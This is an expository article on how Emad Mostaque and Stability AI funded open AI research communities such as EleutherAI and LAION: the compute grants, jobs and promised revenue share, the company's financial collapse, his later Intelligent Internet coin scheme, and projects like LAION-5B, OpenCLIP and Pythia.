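# How Emad Mostaque and Stability AI funded open AI research communities

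## The open communities and Mostaque's reasons for funding them

Emad Mostaque is a British businessman and former hedge fund manager who co-founded the London company Stability AI in 2020 and ran it until March 2024. From about 2021 he funded volunteer groups that build AI models in public, at first with his own money and later with the company's. EleutherAI worked on language models, LAION on collections of captioned images, Harmonai on music, OpenBioML on biology, MedARC on medicine, and CarperAI on training models to give answers that people prefer. He mainly gave them compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Some members also got jobs or grants.

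The company became widely known in August 2022, when it released Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. The model had open weights, meaning that anyone could download its trained numbers and run it. Two months later Stability AI (2022) announced $101 million from investors. Mostaque resigned as chief executive and left the board in March 2024, after what Fortune (2024) described as quarrels with investors and waves of departures among senior staff.

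### How an open community works

An open community is a research group, mostly of volunteers, that works in public on a chat server and releases its results. EleutherAI began in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. Its early members wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had recently unveiled and did not let outsiders download. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview, co-founder Connor Leahy said the goal was a group of independent researchers doing interesting and, with luck, useful work. He rejected the idea that they had set out to build an alternative to OpenAI's models.

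Some of those researchers later described how the community ran in *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Anyone can enter the server, and almost every channel is open to all. There is no formal membership, so anyone who takes part and calls themselves a member is one. A project starts when someone gets curious about a new paper or a question left over from earlier work, and usually tries something small alone. If others are interested, that person recruits volunteers in the chat. Once the group has decided what the project involves, they ask for a share of the chips available to EleutherAI. They may also get their own channel, where others can follow the work and offer help. Phang and colleagues report that people with no research experience and very little computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

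Phang and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks. Outsiders can take an idea from the chat and publish it first, and nobody can vet a public conversation for dangerous content as carefully as a finished release. Volunteers also lose interest, deliver late or never deliver, and a group that doesn't pay them can do little about it. Phang and colleagues thought EleutherAI would need some way to reward good work if it was to last, which partly explains why it welcomed a patron who could pay salaries.

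Not every community was this open. According to EleutherAI, LAION had a public Discord server but did a substantial part of its research on a second, private one.

### Patrons before Mostaque

Volunteers who write code in the evenings cannot supply the supercomputer needed to train a large model. Mostaque said on the podcast No Priors (2023) that such a model needs five to ten people, a data team and a very large machine, rather than the hundreds of contributors that ordinary open-source software often needs. One of the hosts cited his figure of 150,000 A100 hours for the core training run of Stable Diffusion, a small model by the standards of the time. The A100 was the Nvidia chip that most developers of large models used from 2021 to 2023, and a single one would have taken about 17 years to complete that run.

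EleutherAI had faced this problem in its first weeks and had found outside help. In a light-hearted history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls that Leahy still had free use of TPUs, AI chips that Google lends to researchers, from an earlier attempt to copy GPT-2. The group trained its first models on them. On 2 January 2021 it announced that a second patron, the cloud company CoreWeave, had promised enough graphics chips (GPUs) to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave "very loudly", try to shrink the model to make it cheaper to run, and publish the weights. It had already planned to do the last two. "No money is being exchanged in either direction," the researcher Stella Biderman told members of the server.

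By mid-2021 EleutherAI had code that could train a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the same size as GPT-3. But there was a worldwide shortage of GPUs, and the hardware for training it was not ready. While they waited, members used spare Google chips to train a model with 6 billion parameters.

Others funded open AI research before Mostaque and alongside him. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues thanked Stability AI for supporting EleutherAI, along with CoreWeave, Google's research cloud, Lambda Labs, The Eye and the investor Nat Friedman. Mostaque added wages, support for a wider range of fields, and a cluster of about 4,000 A100 GPUs.

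### His account of how he began

Mostaque has given slightly different accounts of how he came to support open AI communities. In 2020 he helped design Collective and Augmented Intelligence Against COVID-19, a project that launched at Stanford University that July and aimed to use AI to sort the world's research on the disease. He said on No Priors that the project asked companies for access to their models and that some refused despite its prominence. He then began to support EleutherAI.

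Mostaque became more involved through image generation. In early 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, and hobbyists found they could use it to steer image generators with words. Mostaque built such a generator at home. A picture from it sold for $3,500 as an NFT (a digital certificate of ownership), and the money went to COVID relief in India. After that, he said, he gave jobs to developers and compute to people making models, paid for the shared notebooks in which they ran their code, and gave a grant to Midjourney, later a leading image company. He used his own money for all of this. Stability AI took its later form towards the end of 2021, after he dropped a plan to join the communities in a DAO, a group that its members run by votes recorded on a blockchain.

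Outside sources confirm only part of this account. In June 2023 Forbes questioned the organisations that Mostaque had listed as partners when pitching to investors. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) reports that three of them had no record of a partnership with Stability AI. UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, confirmed only a COVID-19 data initiative from the company's early days. Mostaque answered that the partnerships belonged to the COVID project. The project was therefore real, but it had less backing than he had suggested. Mostaque is the only source for the refusals, the part of the story that explains his motive, and he named no company on the podcast.

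### The reasons he gave

Mostaque's most frequent reason concerned who should control AI. Days after the release of Stable Diffusion, he told the columnist Parmy Olson that decisions about such models should not belong to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" (Taipei Times, 2022). That December, in Mercury's profile *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022), he asked whether anyone wanted "this all-powerful technology in the hands of the big tech guys". His best evidence was that OpenAI did not offer its tools in Ukraine in January 2023. If OpenAI had been the only supplier, he said, a whole country under attack would have gone without them. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made access difficult and that it was working to widen access (Smith, 2023, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*).

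The Ukrainian case is a good argument for open weights, since nobody can withdraw a file that people have already downloaded. It is weaker support for the larger claim about control. Olson objected that giving a product away does not make it democratic, because democracy needs governance and Stable Diffusion had almost none. In Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, an interview from November 2022, Lukas Biewald said that people who disagree with a community can copy its work and leave, but would have to come back to Mostaque for chips to train anything substantial. Mostaque agreed that Stability AI had "a lot of control over GPU access", adding "it's the spice". He thought this was wrong in the long run and wanted independent foundations and national computing centres to take over. Open weights determine who may use a finished model, but whoever owns the cluster still decides which models get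 trained.

Mostaque also had a more practical reason, which was that academics lacked computing power. On No Priors, he said a university researcher had "a couple of GPUs" and could otherwise join a big technology company or found a start-up. He told Weights & Biases that applying to use a public supercomputer took six to twelve months, far too long for such a fast-moving field, and he singled out Summit, a United States government machine, as bureaucratic. He offered active community members with good ideas quick access to between one and 500 A100 GPUs. EleutherAI's long wait for hardware in 2021 supports his claim of a shortage. He was perhaps too pessimistic about the public machines, since by February 2023 he was announcing a grant of seven million hours on Summit.

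Training a model is expensive, but once it is trained, anyone can run or adapt it cheaply. Mostaque concluded that base models, the general-purpose models on which others build, are infrastructure, like a 5G network, and that governments should help pay for them. Stability AI made this argument to the United States Senate in May 2023, writing that open models would be a "backbone of our digital economy" that the public must be able to scrutinise. There is a respectable case for paying collectively for something that is expensive to make and nearly free to copy. But Mostaque was paying for it with venture capital, and his investors wanted a return. He assured Smith that they were not pressing him to commercialise, but fourteen months later he had quarrelled with them and left the company.

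Mostaque also argued that if models are infrastructure, each country will want its own. He described a Malawi model that learned from Malawian children, Indian and Japanese models, and training on the archives of national broadcasters. On No Priors he asked who was building the models for Japan and India and answered, "Well, we are." The need has turned out to be real. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code, and a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. Both fit what he described, but local institutions built them, and the Swiss consortium used public supercomputers.

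Mostaque also thought that openness would make money. Stability AI would give the core models away and charge for running them at scale and for fitting them to a customer's own material, which he called a "tried and tested" business model. The main customers would be film studios and owners of private data, because no bank or hospital could expect OpenAI to install GPT-3 on its premises. He told No Priors that he had expected the big companies to stay closed for four or five years, until one of them gave its model away to undercut the rest. Stability AI would do so first. Meta released LLaMA in the same month as that interview, and it is the first entry in the timeline of open-weight models in Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*. Mostaque was right about how the big companies would open up, and this soon brought in competitors who could afford to give away much more than he could.

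Mostaque constantly faced the objection that open release is dangerous. He never claimed that AI was harmless, and in Fortune (2023) he granted that in the worst case it "basically controls humanity". He answered the objection in several ways, some better than others.

One of Mostaque's reasons was that withholding a model achieves little. He said that OpenAI had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but EleutherAI had since published comparable models and "the world hasn't ended". He also argued that hostile states had their own chips and that the public would learn to distrust pictures. He was speaking in November 2022 and relying on ten weeks of experience with Stable Diffusion, which is a short trial. That same month, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of the next version, mainly, he told Mercury, to make it harder to produce such pictures of children. The old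 version stayed in circulation, with a safety filter that any user could switch off. A year later, researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, the public list of 5.85 billion captioned images from which its training data came. Mostaque had also planned a $200,000 prize for software that detects fakes, but he shelved it when somebody pointed out that a better detector helps people train models to make better fakes.

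Another reply was the political question of who gets to decide when Indians are ready for a technology that Californians already use. This objection has force against a company that appoints itself the judge, but not against laws, which Mostaque favoured.

His most interesting answer concerned model size. "Small models are not the issue," he told Weights & Biases. He saw the danger in very large models that secretive companies trained without supervision, whereas anyone could inspect an open model and its training data. He wanted developers to register any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and in March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. His position is consistent as long as open models stay small, which he expected them to do. He told No Priors that language models did not need more than about 100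 billion parameters and that small ones would "outperform large models massively". But in July 2024 Meta published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters. The strongest open models are now only months behind the strongest closed ones, so a rule like the one he proposed would probably cover them too.

### Two forecasts and the gap in 2026

Mostaque made two conflicting predictions about open and closed models. In November 2022 he told Weights & Biases that "open source will always lag closed source" because a company can always take the open model, train it further on better data and keep the result to itself. He hoped only to keep the lag short. In February 2023 he said on No Priors that there was "no way that private enterprise can keep up with us". He said that national supercomputers gave his network more compute than Microsoft or Google, and that it had help from academia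 and no costs. He predicted that all base models would be open and that private companies would refine them.

A measurement from December 2026 favours the earlier Mostaque. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model on an index of ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. A closed model had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka also gives the lag on the day each model's weights came out:

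| Open-weight model | Maker | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, which suggests that public tests make open models look better than they are. It also found that the gap was narrowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, but Raschka's figures show no such narrowing. Laboratories may also have stronger models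 that they have not released, which would make the true gap larger. Open models trail in all of these measurements. The newsletter Interconnects describes "perpetual catch-up", which is roughly what Mostaque predicted in 2022.

In February 2023 Mostaque contrasted private enterprise with the open network. He did not foresee that the open models catching up would come from private companies. Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in China and Amazon in the United States now make the best open-weight models. Lambert lists EleutherAI in a separate, stricter category of groups that publish their training data and code along with the weights. Publishing the data used to be central to Mostaque's case, since outsiders could argue about the pictures in LAION's collection only because LAION had published the list. When Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, none came with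 the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

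## How the support worked, what it cost and how it ended

### From a DAO of DAOs to a company

In late 2021 Mostaque wanted a way to hold the communities together and reward their members. His first idea was a "DAO of DAOs", in which each community could have been a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) and a larger DAO would have joined them. He soon gave this up as too difficult. He told Weights & Biases that this took "a month or so", but three months later he told No Priors that it took about a week. Neither account covers how the DAO would have measured contributions or where its money would have come from.

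He settled instead on a company that would sell services around open models. A company could raise venture capital, but it also changed who was in charge. Members of a DAO vote on how to spend its money, whereas Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI's 'complicated' founder*, that he had most of the votes at Stability AI and nobody could remove him. The communities would now depend on gifts and wages that the company could stop.

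### Time on the cluster

The most valuable support volunteers received was time on a cluster of about 4,000 A100 chips that Stability AI rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In November 2022 Amazon announced that Stability AI had picked AWS as its preferred cloud provider and was setting up one of the largest machine-learning clusters on AWS. Mostaque compared the cluster with JUWELS Booster, a German public supercomputer with 3,744 chips, and with the 640-chip Cambridge-1, which he called the fastest in Britain.

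In November 2022 the usual way to get chips was to join a community, do useful work there and ask, though Mostaque said that a grant portal was on its way. Members could get from one to 500 A100s, depending on how good their idea was, and having a team drawn from the community improved their chances. The company funded most proposals for generating images, sound or video, the fields in which it hoped to make money. It also backed some work with no commercial purpose, and Mostaque gave OpenBioML as an example. He admitted to Weights & Biases that this system was "quite a centralized thing", and he worried that the field would break up into "fiefdoms" without a better way of sharing out chips.

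The largest of these allotments, 500 A100s for 30 days, came to 360,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). That is more than twice what the core training run of Stable Diffusion used. Stability AI later owed Amazon $7 million for August 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site. If that sum paid for 4,000 A100s running all month, each GPU-hour cost about $2.35, and the allotment was worth roughly $850,000. The real rate was lower if the cluster had grown by then, as Mostaque had said it would.

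Mostaque asked for little in return. When the interviewer, Biewald, asked whether someone who trained a music model on the cluster had to give it to the community afterwards, Mostaque said no: "We encourage open source". The first cluster gave priority to open work, but he was planning an incubator and a venture capital arm for people who preferred to keep their models private, and more clusters for them and for the company's own use. CoreWeave had asked for more in 2021, when it offered EleutherAI chips on the understanding that the weights would be public.

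### Jobs, doctorates and a share of the income

Some community members became employees, with a salary, benefits and equity. Mostaque said that researchers' contracts let them open-source anything they made unless they and the company had specifically agreed otherwise. Product teams could talk to the researchers but could not set them deadlines, because he believed that research goes wrong when products drive it. He also let them use a great deal of compute. He said that most researchers had enough compute for only one training run, perhaps with half as much again in reserve, and he thought this was a poor way to get breakthroughs. He acknowledged that one could say "we went overboard on compute".

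These terms were attractive to scientists, but they also meant that the people who made the company's models did not have to make anything it could sell, and that competitors could use their work for free. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that for a long time the company gave models away and looked for revenue elsewhere.

The company had also paid for "a handful" of doctorates by November 2022. Mostaque planned to fund 100 more students over the following year and provide compute for their laboratories. An independent board would choose the students, because he saw that the company's commercial interests might otherwise affect the choice.

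His most unusual promise was that Stability AI would set aside 10% of its revenue from running any open model for customers. Half of this would go to the model's developers, even if they did not work for the company. The other half would go into a community pool. Every developer affiliated with Stability AI could vote on which research the pool should support, and this vote was almost all that remained of the DAO.

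The revenue share would have been worth much less to researchers than the free chips. At $2.35 an hour each, 500 A100s would use up a $50,000 pool in less than two days. The developers' model would have had to earn about $17 million, more than the company expected from all its sales in 2023, for their half of the pool to match the 30-day allotment.

### Which promises he kept

There is good independent evidence for the jobs and the free compute. In *Leaving Stability*, Paul Scotti describes joining the company from the communities. He was a neuroscientist at Princeton when he joined LAION's Discord server and began leading a volunteer project to reconstruct what people see from their brain scans. Stability AI hired one of his collaborators, Tanishq Abraham, as a research director. Abraham founded MedARC and offered Scotti a full-time job doing the same research in the open for more than Princeton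 paid him.

Scotti also says the shared cluster gave the scattered volunteers both more chips and a common file system and set-up, so one person could easily run a variation of an experiment that somebody else had started. According to Scotti, the company also gave free compute to EleutherAI, LAION, OpenBioML and CarperAI.

The evidence for the revenue share is much weaker, so it is safest to treat the scheme as a promise. In November 2022 Mostaque expected the community pool to start in a month or two. Mathews and Garfinkle describe the company's finances at length without mentioning any payment from the pool, but they were writing about the investors and may not have asked about it.

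Mostaque also planned to turn the communities into independent foundations. He was still looking for a suitable structure for EleutherAI and was considering modelling it on the Linux Foundation, which supports a free operating system. He thought a language model needed input from more people than an operating system did, because people could do much more with a language model. EleutherAI became a non-profit institute in 2023.

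The communities were supposed to become independent of Stability AI, including for compute, which governments and others would eventually supply. Mostaque openly acknowledged that this would benefit him too, telling Weights & Biases that it "saves our costs". The communities therefore needed the company to stay solvent until someone else paid for their compute.

### Why the money ran out

Stability AI was behind on its bills even before it became famous. For part of 2022, it was lending out chips while it owed AWS a backlog of payments for renting them. A former employee told Mathews and Garfinkle that life at the company that year was "very hand-to-mouth". Mostaque was raising money from family, friends and "anybody who would listen to him". The company cleared the backlog only when the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led its $101 million funding round that autumn.

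The new money did not last long. In March 2024 Forbes published figures from an internal forecast of October 2023, in which the company expected to spend $99 million on compute that year, almost as much as it had raised in the round. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil* adds $54 million for staff, which brought total costs to $153 million against income of $11 million. The company had less than $4 million left in cash.

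The company coped by leaving cloud bills unpaid. Data Center Dynamics, again citing Forbes, reports that Stability AI underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay its $7 million August bill when it fell due at the end of October. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to CoreWeave, which had earlier supported EleutherAI. Estimates of the total debt vary. The Decoder's *Stability AI reportedly runs out of money and in negotiations to sell* puts the company's liabilities to cloud providers at $100 million, far more than the total of these bills.

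Giving volunteers free use of the cluster made Stability AI's losses worse, but the underlying problem was that the services business, which was supposed to pay for everything, hardly existed. According to the forecast, staff alone cost almost five times what the company earned, so it would have made a heavy loss even if Amazon had charged nothing. Much of the compute also went into the company's own models. *Instability at Stability AI*, a summary of the Forbes findings from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists failed negotiations with Samsung, Snap, Canva and the government of Singapore, the kinds of customer that Mostaque's plan relied on.

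His larger rivals had cloud companies to help pay for compute. OpenAI had Microsoft, and Anthropic had Amazon and Google. Stability AI had no such partner. Its closest equivalent was the chipmaker Intel, which agreed in October 2023 to invest just under $50 million. According to *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023), part of the money depended on Stability AI using Intel's processors. Stability AI denied that any of its capital came with such a condition. Forbes later found that Intel had paid only $20 million.

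Bergen and Metz also report that the company was spending about $8 million a month that autumn. The forecast works out to nearly $13 million a month. Their figure may be lower because their sources left out bills the company was putting off.

By then Stability AI hoped to charge for computing power, which gave it a reason to stop lending chips to volunteers for free. The October forecast included $139 million in 2024 from renting its compute to others as a "managed service", about 98% of that year's expected revenue. The company also considered passing on a set of A100s, which it leased through CoreWeave, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. An employee told Forbes that "there wasn't any management happening".

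### The end of the free cluster

Stability AI eventually shut down the part of its computing system that outsiders could use. Scotti gives no date, but he was writing after a leading machine-learning conference had accepted one of his papers for its 2024 meeting, so the shutdown probably happened between the missed payments of autumn 2023 and the middle of 2024. Scotti resigned after more than a year at the company.

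Scotti lost or gave up both his job and his laboratory's computers because of these events, yet he is forgiving. He calls the arrangement "a bit too good to be true". The open projects brought in no revenue, and he thinks closing the cluster may have been the right decision for a start-up that had to survive. He still believes that open science of this kind could achieve much more with the right support. His account is probably the fairest verdict on the scheme from someone who benefited from it. The research model worked while somebody paid for it, but a start-up that was losing money was the wrong body to fund it.

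Mostaque defended his record after he resigned. He wrote that few companies were building leading models of so many kinds after two years, that others had spent much more for a fraction of the revenue, and that OpenAI had had "7 years and over a billion to build, plus Microsoft". He admitted to mistakes in managing people, called himself "a bit of a weird CEO", and said that the company had only started focusing on revenue in late 2023. "We made a company that could do hard things, but not easy things," he wrote, as The Decoder reports. He told Mathews and Garfinkle that it would have been "weird" for a company working on such new technology to have a defined business strategy in its early days.

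The revenue figures partly support him. In a post he later deleted, Mostaque put revenue at $1.2 million for August 2023 and expected $3 million for November. A forecast for February 2024 put revenue at $5.4 million and costs at $8 million. That is fast growth, and most AI companies of the time were losing money. But the comparison with OpenAI does not help his case much, because Stability AI lacked Microsoft's backing. His late turn to revenue also weakens his case. By November 2022 he had committed the company to a cluster and open-ended research, and he was planning to fund a hundred doctorates. He was also telling Weights & Biases that selling services around open-source software was a "very well established" model.

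### Schelling AI and the Intelligent Internet

After leaving, Mostaque went back to the idea he had dropped in 2021. His next project, Schelling AI, was named after the Schelling point, a term in game theory for a choice on which people converge without talking to each other. In an interview about the project for TheSequence's *The Sequence Chat*, he used the example of Bitcoin, which pays people in new coins for running specialised computers. He estimated that its network used 160 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with about 350 for all the world's data centres. He reasoned that if coins could attract that much hardware to a task with no other use, they might also attract it to open AI.

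Mostaque told TheSequence that training a complete model on scattered computers would always lag behind training it in one place, because the machines lose time communicating. He expected a few large organisations to supply the base models and many small contributors to improve them and their data. He also said he was "somewhat disillusioned" with crypto projects that pursued decentralisation for its own sake. He described no finished product in the interview. In September 2024 the organisers of *Crypto Research Day 2024* in Singapore were still introducing him as the founder of Schelling.ai.

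By the following summer he was promoting a more detailed scheme, the Intelligent Internet. IQ.wiki's *Intelligent Internet* dates its "Master Plan" to 24 July 2025. Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* proposes that operators of large computing clusters, called National Champions, do work of public benefit, such as training an open model, cleaning a dataset or answering people's questions. Each piece of work would earn a score and produce a receipt with a digital fingerprint that lets others check it. The Champions would then vote on whether to add a block of transactions, containing one receipt, to a shared ledger. If the score was high enough and Champions with two-thirds of the money at stake approved, the system would create new "Foundation Coins".

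The coin supply copies Bitcoin's. Each block would at first create 50 coins, and the reward would halve every 210,000 blocks, so the total could never exceed 21 million. Bitcoin's reward also halves every 210,000 blocks, so Mostaque's claim that the new coin's reward halves twice as fast is true only if the new network produces blocks twice as quickly.

Champions would earn coins for doing open work. A treasury would also take a share of all new coins and fees, destroy some and give out the rest as grants for public datasets, model training and open-source tools. A volunteer group without its own chips would presumably depend on the grants. The whitepaper leaves the split between destroying and granting to be decided later. The founding Champions would control the treasury at first. Later, a council of AI agents would supervise it, with human overseers signing off on the council's decisions.

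The scheme would free open research from venture capital, but it would not make chips cheaper. The Champions would have to pay for electricity in ordinary money, so they would need to sell their coins. Mostaque describes each coin as backed by useful work, but the work is already done and its results are free to all, so the coin gives its owner no claim on them. Its price would depend on people wanting it for fees or hoping that it will rise. Without such buyers, the Champions would face large bills for models that anyone can download, as Stability AI did in October 2023. Only twelve Champions would launch the network, so the hardware would also be in the hands of a small group at the start.

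None of the payment system existed in April 2026. Own Your Mind's *Intelligent Internet*, a review on a small site that rates such projects, found no blockchain, no coin, no validators (the operators who would check the receipts) and no disclosed funding. Mostaque was the sole director of the parent company, L42 Ltd, which he had set up in April 2024, within weeks of leaving Stability AI.

The project had nevertheless released nine models, twenty datasets and II-Agent, a program for building AI agents, all under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. One of the datasets contains 2.2 million examples of medical reasoning. The project's medical models are small enough to run on a personal computer. The team made them by further training Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

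## What each community received and produced

### LAION

LAION had already published a large dataset when Mostaque discovered the group. Christoph Schuhmann, who teaches physics and computer science at a German secondary school, helped start it in 2021 with other members of a Discord server for AI enthusiasts. OpenAI had just presented DALL-E, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions, and Schuhmann worried that a few companies would end up controlling such models. According to a Bloomberg profile that Gulf News reprinted, the volunteers had 3 million captioned images within a few weeks and released a set of 400 million after three months. In 2021 they received a one-off donation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

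Mostaque joined the LAION volunteers' chat and offered to pay for computing power without conditions. He wanted to start a business in open image generation and hoped to train its product on LAION's data. The volunteers took him for a crank. "We were very skeptical in the beginning," Schuhmann said, but about four weeks later they got access to cloud chips that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000.

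The group built its next dataset, LAION-5B, from Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold about 3 billion web pages. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. The group's software searched the pages' code for images with alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for blind readers and search engines. About 300 cheap rented computers then downloaded the images, each processing 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that pace, 50 billion images would take four to six months.

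Alt text is often useless as a caption, so the team used OpenAI's CLIP model to find pairs whose text matched the picture. CLIP turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, which have a higher similarity score if the picture and text match. The team threw out English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, cut-offs they had chosen by looking at test results. This removed about 90% of the 50 billion candidates. Of the 5.85 billion pairs left, 2.32 billion had English captions and 2.26 billion had captions in other languages. The rest had captions whose language the software could not identify, mostly names of products and places.

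This method is cheap, but it passes CLIP's faults on to the dataset. OpenAI never published CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot easily identify those faults. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive caption can score higher than a harmless one. They labelled most pornographic and violent images instead of deleting them, so that researchers could study them, and recommended the dataset for academic research only. Within months, Stable Diffusion, the model on which Stability AI built its business, had been trained on parts of it.

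Mostaque was one of several backers of LAION-5B. In the 31 March announcement, *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) thanks Hugging Face, Doodlebot and Stability AI for computing resources. In the later paper, Schuhmann and colleagues name Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors and thank Mostaque personally for "financial and computation support".

LAION-5B would probably have existed without Mostaque, though perhaps later. Schuhmann told Bloomberg that his team could do such work with "maybe a budget of $10,000 from donors". That is plausible. Beaumont reports that one chip could score 1,800 images a second with the small CLIP model, so scoring all 50 billion images would take about 7,700 GPU-hours. At $2.35 an hour, the rate estimated from Amazon's bill, that would cost about $18,000, which Hugging Face or another donor could have paid.

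LAION's own CLIP models cost far more. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not its 400 million training pairs, so LAION set out to reproduce it on public data with a free program called OpenCLIP. The usual test is to have the model label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, without any special training for the task. Beaumont (2022), in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, gives these results, with H/14 and g/14 being larger designs than L/14:

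| Model | Where it was trained | Images seen in training, with repeats | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | OpenAI | 12 billion | 75.4% |
| LAION L/14 | JUWELS Booster | 32 billion | 75.3% |
| LAION g/14 | Stability AI's cluster | 12 billion | 76.6% |
| LAION H/14 | Stability AI's cluster | 32 billion | 78.0% |

LAION matched OpenAI's L/14 on a German public supercomputer but needed Stability AI's chips to go beyond it. The H/14 run used 824 A100s, each processing 30 to 42 images a second. At that rate, training took 210,000 to 300,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $500,000 to $700,000. The true cost was higher, because about halfway through training the models' error rate rose sharply and stayed high. The team tried several remedies before finding that storing numbers in a different format, bfloat16, solved the problem. LAION later trained an even larger model on 512 chips,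 again with compute from Stability AI, and reached 80% zero-shot accuracy (*REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*).

It is hard to think of anyone else who would have given volunteers that much computing time in 2022. Jülich, the research centre that runs JUWELS Booster, might have, but probably not as quickly. Stability AI also benefited, because Stable Diffusion 2 used H/14's text encoder to process users' prompts.

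LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it contained links to child abuse images, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION is still active in 2026. Its LAION-BVD dataset applies its earlier method to video, with 1.3 billion links from Common Crawl. For *LAION Big Video Dataset*, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues downloaded 80 million of the videos, totalling 10 million hours. Most of their partners are German research institutions, including Jülich and the University of Tübingen. LAION has since released LAION-Audio-XL, a large collection of sounds with descriptions, and CLAP2, a family of five models that match sounds to text much as CLIP matches pictures to text.

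### EleutherAI

EleutherAI was close to collapse in the spring of 2022. In its history of the period, the group recalls that "we sometimes wondered if EleutherAI was over". That February it had published GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that was then the largest freely available language model. Several leaders then left. Connor Leahy and Sid Black founded Conjecture, an AI safety company, and Leo Gao and Ben Wang joined OpenAI. Most of the people experienced in image generation went to Stability AI.

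Stella Biderman spent that summer planning how to revive EleutherAI. She thought it was very hard to teach people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then keep them working for free. She moved research projects back onto the public server and helped contributors find money to work on them part-time. EleutherAI credits Stability AI with "critical support" at this stage.

Accounts differ on when that support began. Mostaque dated it to the aftermath of his COVID project in 2020. LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023), a reprint from TechCrunch, says the two became well acquainted in late 2022. That is too late, because the same article says EleutherAI helped create the first Stable Diffusion, which came out in August 2022. EleutherAI dates the support to the reorganisation that began that month. When it announced GPT-NeoX-20B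 in early 2022, it thanked only CoreWeave for the chips. Mostaque may well have paid individual members earlier, especially those who made image generators, but EleutherAI as a group seems to have received substantial help only from about August 2022. He was helping LAION by March of that year at the latest.

In March 2023 EleutherAI announced that it was becoming a non-profit research institute. LBCI lists Stability AI among the institute's backers, along with Hugging Face, the design company Canva and two earlier supporters, Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman. By then, over twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time.

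The main result of this period was Pythia, a set of language models for studying how such models learn. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, they trained every model on the same text in the same order. They also saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, so others could see what it had learned by any given point and which text it had just been trained on. No other public set of models had all these features.

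Biderman and colleagues used the models for three studies. In the first, they found that whether a model read a passage early or late in training made no difference to how likely it was to memorise it. In the second, they resumed training from a late snapshot with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the model's gender bias on a test. In the third, they found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about frequently mentioned things, but only after about 45% of their training, while smaller models mostly did not.

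Stability AI provided the compute for training Pythia's 16 models, and CoreWeave provided some of the compute for testing them. Training the whole set took about 200,000 GPU-hours, worth nearly $500,000, if the A100 GPUs ran at 40% of their top speed. This estimate assumes that each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a common rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token.

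EleutherAI might have found the computing power for Pythia elsewhere. CoreWeave had provided it for GPT-NeoX-20B, which by the same rule took about half as much computation. But LBCI reports that CoreWeave gave chips in exchange for models its customers could use. Pythia was a poor fit for such a deal because Biderman and colleagues deliberately put consistency before performance, and none of their models was as large as GPT-NeoX-20B. Mostaque usually asked for little in return, which suited this kind of research. Without him, Pythia would probably have come later or been smaller.

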